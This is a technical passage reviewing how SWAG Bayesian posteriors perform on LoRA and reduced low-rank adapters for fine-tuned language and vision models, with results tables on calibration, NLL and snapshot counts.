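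With LoRA, SWAG has to describe only the adapter weights. For K = 20, this takes 0.4 gigabytes, compared with about 600 gigabytes for the whole network. This makes SWAG practical on such a model, but the covariance is still hard to estimate. The adapters have over 900 times as many weights as the 4,866-weight regression network, and having fewer weights doesn't make successive snapshots less correlated.

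### SWAG-LoRA on multiple-choice questions

In *Gaussian Stochastic Weight Averaging for Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*, Onal, Flöge and colleagues (2024) fitted SWAG to the adapters of LLaMA-2-7B. They fine-tuned the model on four multiple-choice question sets: OpenBookQA (OBQA), CommonsenseQA, and the easy and challenge parts of the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC-E and ARC-C). The standard training sets range from 1,119 questions (ARC-C) to 9,741 (CommonsenseQA), so "little data" here means thousands of examples.

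They used rank-8 adapters and collected snapshots at a constant learning rate, half the maximum rate of the fine-tuning run. They describe one snapshot per epoch as the general practice but do not report T or K. Each prediction used S = 15 draws. The ensembles and MultiSWAG had five members, and each result is an average over three training runs.

The table also includes MC dropout and Laplace-LoRA, which applies the Laplace approximation to the adapter weights. The figures for Laplace-LoRA come from the paper that introduced it.

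| Method | OBQA accuracy (%) | OBQA NLL | OBQA ECE | ARC-C accuracy (%) | ARC-C NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 77.9 | 0.68 | 0.091 | 57.8 | 1.14 |
| MC dropout | 77.7 | 0.68 | 0.087 | 55.4 | 1.20 |
| Ensemble of LoRA models | 78.0 | 0.68 | 0.090 | 57.6 | 1.08 |
| SWA | 81.2 | 1.00 | 0.149 | 63.5 | 1.87 |
| SWAG | 81.9 | 0.60 | 0.048 | 62.3 | 1.12 |
| MultiSWA | 83.3 | 1.00 | 0.080 | 67.3 | 1.19 |
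| MultiSWAG | 82.8 | 0.49 | 0.047 | 66.5 | 0.91 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 78.9 | 0.65 | 0.064 | 65.3 | 0.88 |

The averaged weights (SWA) were more accurate than plain LoRA but much more overconfident. Sampling around them removed most of the overconfidence and left accuracy about the same. Compared with plain LoRA, a single SWAG model's NLL was better on OBQA and ARC-E, about the same on ARC-C, and worse on CommonsenseQA (0.79 against 0.69). MultiSWAG was clearly better than plain LoRA and the LoRA ensemble on all four datasets.

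The identical NLLs for SWA and MultiSWA on OBQA (1.00, with a standard error of 0.03) look like a copying error. MultiSWA's NLL was about a third lower than SWA's on each of the other three datasets, and its ECE on OBQA was nearly half SWA's.

Extra training may explain part of SWA's effect. *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces* (Dubovik, Marszałek and colleagues, 2026) reprints the plain LoRA baseline from the Laplace-LoRA paper, which used the same language model. That baseline had an accuracy of 66.3 per cent and an NLL of 3.28 on ARC-C, compared with 57.8 per cent and 1.14 for the baseline of Onal and colleagues. This is what one would expect if Onal and colleagues' baseline had trained for less time. Further training makes a model more accurate and more overconfident, and SWA changed the results in the same ways. An ordinary LoRA run with as many steps as the SWAG run would show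 how much of the accuracy gain comes from averaging.

SWAG did worse when the test questions came from a different dataset. Onal and colleagues trained models on OBQA and tested them on ARC and on law and computer science questions from the MMLU exam benchmark. A single SWAG model had a worse NLL than plain LoRA on all four test sets, for example 1.64 against 1.40 on law. MultiSWAG was better on the two ARC sets and slightly worse on the two MMLU sets. This differs from the sleep study, where SWAG's covariance helped on shifted data. The LoRA ensemble, which had barely changed accuracy or NLL, was best at telling unfamiliar questions from familiar ones. It scored 0.94 (0.5 is chance) on ARC-E, against 0.78 for plain LoRA and 0.72 for SWAG.

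### Reducing the trained weights further

Dubovik and colleagues shrank the space that SWAG has to describe. They put a small square matrix R between the two thin ones and trained only R:

W = W₀ + ARB

A and B stay fixed. By default they come from a singular value decomposition of the pretrained matrix W₀, which finds the directions in which W₀ acts most strongly. Each adapted matrix then has r² trained weights, or 64 at rank 8. Adapting the language model RoBERTa-large this way in 96 places takes 6,144 trained weights, while ordinary rank-8 LoRA adapters in 48 places have 786,432.

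This makes the low-rank part of the covariance much easier to estimate. By the earlier calculation, if a single direction among the d weights has 1,000 times the variance of the others and K = 10, the best combination of stored deviations has only about 1 per cent of its squared length along the true direction with ordinary LoRA, but 62 per cent with the reduced adapter.

The reduced form also removes a redundancy. In ordinary LoRA, doubling A and halving B leaves the product AB unchanged, and at rank 8 each adapted matrix has 64 independent directions that leave it unchanged. The data don't constrain movement along these directions, but SWAG still counts it as variance. With A and B fixed, every change to R changes the model's weights.

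The fixed matrices limit what the posterior can represent, because every sample stays in the space they define. Dubovik and colleagues compared the default matrices with random matrices and matrices of cosine waves, using the Laplace approximation. On LLaMA-2-7B at adapter rank 32, the default reached 82 per cent accuracy on ARC-E and the other two stayed below 40 per cent, so a better covariance could not make up for a poorly chosen space.

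The paper fine-tunes RoBERTa-large on four text-classification tasks whose standard training sets range from about 2,500 to 67,000 examples. The burn-in before collecting snapshots lasts 10 epochs on two tasks and 25 on the other two. The paper does not report how often snapshots are saved after that. At rank 8 and K = 10, SWAG stores about 74,000 numbers for the reduced adapter and 9.4 million for ordinary LoRA.

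They also varied K in both forms. The table gives the NLL on CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical) and MRPC (judging whether two sentences mean the same thing). LoRA has rank 8, and the reduced adapter has rank 16 and about 25,000 weights.

| K | CoLA, LoRA | CoLA, reduced | MRPC, LoRA | MRPC, reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.773 | 0.396 | 0.759 | 0.426 |
| 2 | 0.384 | 0.372 | 0.331 | 0.270 |
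| 5 | 0.364 | 0.354 | 0.283 | 0.304 |
| 10 | 0.351 | 0.367 | 0.328 | 0.325 |
| 20 | 0.360 | 0.360 | 0.314 | 0.318 |

Most of the gain comes from the first two columns of the deviation matrix. Beyond K = 5, the differences are no larger than the variation between repeated runs. This test seems to have changed only K, the number of deviations kept, whereas T and K grew together in the earlier tests. Two columns are too few to determine the covariance, so the good NLL at K = 2 is little evidence that the covariance is accurate. The fine-tuned models seem to benefit from having some correlated variation in their weights, which makes them less confident.

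Reducing the number of weights also helped without any posterior. On CoLA without SWAG, LoRA at rank 8 had an NLL of 0.933 and the reduced adapter at rank 16 had 0.516. Adding SWAG with K = 10 improved LoRA more and brought the two to similar values, 0.351 and 0.367, but the reduced adapter stored 32 times fewer numbers.

SWAG over ordinary LoRA adapters was poor at recognizing unfamiliar text. Dubovik and colleagues trained on CoLA and used prediction entropy to separate CoLA sentences from those of two other tasks. SWAG-LoRA scored 0.44 and 0.48, slightly worse than chance, while plain LoRA scored 0.67 and 0.75. SWAG had made the model less certain about all the sentences, including those from CoLA. The reduced adapter scored 0.73 and 0.74 with SWAG, but on one of the two tasks it scored 0.84 without it.

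They also tested smaller training sets, cutting the data by up to 90 per cent. Accuracy fell by about the same amount for all the LoRA-based methods, and they concluded that Bayesian learning did not make fine-tuning more robust to limited data.

### SWAG against Laplace in the same reduced space

Dubovik and colleagues fitted both SWAG and a Laplace approximation to reduced adapters of rank 64 on LLaMA-2-7B. The table gives the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of each fine-tuned model before and after adding its posterior.

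| Task | Before SWAG | After SWAG | Before Laplace | After Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OBQA | 0.91 | 0.74 | 1.16 | 0.66 |
| ARC-E | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| ARC-C | 1.97 | 1.46 | 1.30 | 0.97 |

SWAG and Laplace both improved the NLL on every task, but Laplace's NLL was lower each time, and it stored 1.8 million numbers compared with 6.4 million for SWAG. On ARC-C, SWAG's ECE was 0.205, compared with 0.079 for Laplace. Dubovik and colleagues took these results as a reason to choose the Bayesian method carefully for large models.

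However, Laplace used the model from epoch 5, while SWAG began collecting snapshots at epoch 10. On ARC-E and ARC-C, the SWAG run was already more overconfident before it had a posterior. Laplace's prior width was also fitted after training, whereas the paper describes no tuning of SWAG's width. SWAG collected snapshots at a tenth of the learning rate used at the starting checkpoint, which in the one-weight model makes the variance about ten times smaller. A fairer test would fit both posteriors at the same epoch and tune both widths on the same held-out examples.

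The starting epoch matters for Laplace. When Dubovik and colleagues chose the best epoch for each task instead of epoch 5, the ECE on OBQA at rank 32 fell from 0.060 to 0.043. The best epochs were 3, 5 and 7 on the three tasks. Dubovik and colleagues did not report the same experiment for SWAG.

### Saving within an epoch

Nguyen, Cinà and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Low-Rank Posteriors for Scalable Membership Inference*, adapted the collection phase to short runs. They fine-tuned three vision-language models, which answer questions about images, with rank-4 adapters. Their runs lasted at most three epochs, and the invoice data came from a pool of 1,200 documents. They changed the usual recipe in two ways:

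- Collection starts shortly after the validation loss levels off, without waiting for full convergence.
- The program saves snapshots many times per epoch and keeps at most 20 deviations.

Starting collection early also limits overfitting, because less of the collection phase then comes after the validation loss has reached its minimum. The molecular benchmark *MUBen* attributed SWAG's poor NLL to this overfitting.

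Their settings give a start of 0.6 or 0.8, depending on the model, and a saving interval of 0.05, without units. If the start is a fraction of a three-epoch run and the interval is a fraction of an epoch, a run yields about 24 or 12 snapshots. If both are fractions of the whole run, it yields eight or four. In three of these four cases, the deviation matrix doesn't fill its 20 columns. Their formula divides by K − 1 = 19, so with eight columns the low-rank part would be little more than a third of its proper size.

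Nguyen and colleagues then checked the width of the Gaussian, which few studies of SWAG have done. They trained four adapters separately on different random halves of the data and scored each document by the log-odds that a model gave to the correct answers. The mean scores from SWAG's draws ranked the documents almost as the four adapters did (rank correlation 0.93), but the draws varied too little. Their scores spread as widely as the adapters' scores only when the factor multiplying the covariance was about 10. The factor was 2.0 in the main experiments and is 0.5 in the published SWAG formula, so matching the adapters took about 20 times the published variance.

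For each document, they also set a threshold that only 3 per cent of scores should cross if the document was not in the training data. The share that crossed it was 12.7 per cent with a factor of 2 and 9 per cent with a factor of 8. Some of the error remained even at a factor of 10, which they attribute to the assumption that the scores are Gaussian.

The factor of 10 is uncertain. A standard deviation estimated from four adapters has a relative error of about 40 per cent, and averaging over many documents doesn't remove this error, because the same four adapters scored them all. Training on different halves of the data also adds variation that a posterior for one fixed dataset may not have.

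The short collection phase could explain much of the narrowness. For example, if an epoch has 190 steps, collecting over the last 1.2 epochs covers 228 steps. In a direction where consecutive steps have a correlation of 0.99, the snapshots are equivalent to about one independent draw, and the diagonal part captures on average 47 per cent of the variance that a long run would. At a correlation of 0.999, it captures only 7 per cent.

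Nguyen and colleagues list AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, as their optimizer, and Dubovik and colleagues used it for the fine-tuning before the posterior fit. AdamW rescales each weight's step, so the formulas that link the scatter of SGD snapshots to the learning rate and minibatch size do not apply. The posterior's width has to be set using held-out data or separately trained adapters. In the weather experiment of Yadav and colleagues, who also fitted SWAG to LoRA adapters, multiplying the variance by 64 was still not enough, so no single factor works for every model.

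### Collecting the snapshots on the source task

Another option is to collect the snapshots where data are plentiful. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues fitted SWAG on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images, to get a prior for small target tasks. The number of snapshots then doesn't depend on the size of the target dataset. Fitting the prior takes about 30 epochs of pretraining, and users can reuse it for many tasks.

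Fine-tuning a single network with this prior means minimizing

(1/n) [ −Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ) + ½ (θ − θ_SWA)ᵀ(λΣ)⁻¹(θ − θ_SWA) ]

where Σ is the SWAG covariance and λ widens it. The second term penalizes movement away from the pretrained weights, and the penalty is weakest in the directions where SWAG found the most variance. The new output layer has its own prior centred on zero.

If the SWAG Gaussian is the exact ImageNet posterior and both tasks have the same curvature, each fine-tuned weight is an average of its ImageNet value and the value that best fits the target data. With 1,000 target examples and λ = 1, the ImageNet value's share of that average is 99.9 per cent, because ImageNet has 1.28 million examples. Raising λ to 1,000 reduces the share to 56 per cent. At the same λ, the share is 99 per cent with ten target examples and 2.5 per cent with 50,000. This fits the finding of Shwartz-Ziv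 and colleagues that the learned prior helps most at intermediate dataset sizes. They chose λ on held-out target data.

On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 labelled images, a single network with the learned SWAG prior had a reported error rate of 27 per cent, compared with 36 per cent for standard fine-tuning. Averaging the predictions of ten weight vectors, drawn from the target posterior with a sampler based on stochastic gradients, did better still. It also beat an ensemble of ten fine-tuned networks, which all started from the same pretrained weights and tended to stay in the same basin. With an ordinary prior centred on zero, averaging was less accurate than standard fine-tuning but had a better negative log-likelihood, so some of the improvement in the probabilities comes from averaging and not from the SWAG prior.

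Harvey and colleagues repeated the single-network comparison on five datasets, tuning each method separately for each training set. Standard fine-tuning reached 78 to 82 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 labels, above both the 64 per cent reported earlier and the 73 per cent reported for the learned prior. With 5 to 300 examples per class, informative priors gave no gain or a loss on two datasets, gains of 1.5 to 3 points on two others, and a gain of more than 8 points on the fifth.

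The re-test also cast doubt on Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues' explanation for the gains. They had found that the CIFAR-10 test loss rose much more slowly along the five leading SWAG directions than along random ones, and argued that the prior aligns the training and test losses. In the re-test, that alignment varied widely from one small training sample to the next. The equal-variance prior also did about as well as the SWAG covariance, so most of the benefit seems to come from staying close to the pretrained weights.

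### Snapshots, weights or pretraining

The case for more snapshots is the weakest of the three. None of these studies varied T or the saving interval while keeping the rest of training fixed, and the tests of K showed little gain beyond two to five columns. Saving within an epoch prevents a three-epoch run from ending with only one or two snapshots. Beyond that, lengthening the collection phase should help more than saving more often.

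Training fewer weights had clearer benefits, reducing storage and making the plain model less overconfident, but it did not make SWAG's final NLL reliably better than with ordinary LoRA. The re-tested baselines show that pretraining accounts for most of the accuracy, but SWAG's results on the pretrained networks in *MUBen* show that it does not guarantee good uncertainty estimates.

To separate the three effects, an experiment could start with one pretrained model and draw many training sets of 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 examples. It would compare:

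- five, 20 and 100 snapshots from the same number of steps, and then from a collection phase ten times as long
- ordinary LoRA and the reduced adapter, at the same K and with widths tuned on the same held-out examples
- a pretrained and a random start, in a network small enough to train both ways

Each comparison would also need the SWA mean and an ordinary model trained for the same number of steps as baselines, since either could produce gains similar to SWAG's.

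The reduced adapters would also allow the missing comparison with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. At rank 2, the RoBERTa-large adapter has only 384 trained weights. With 100 training examples, computing the full gradient at every step is practical, so researchers could compare SWAG's variance with the posterior's.
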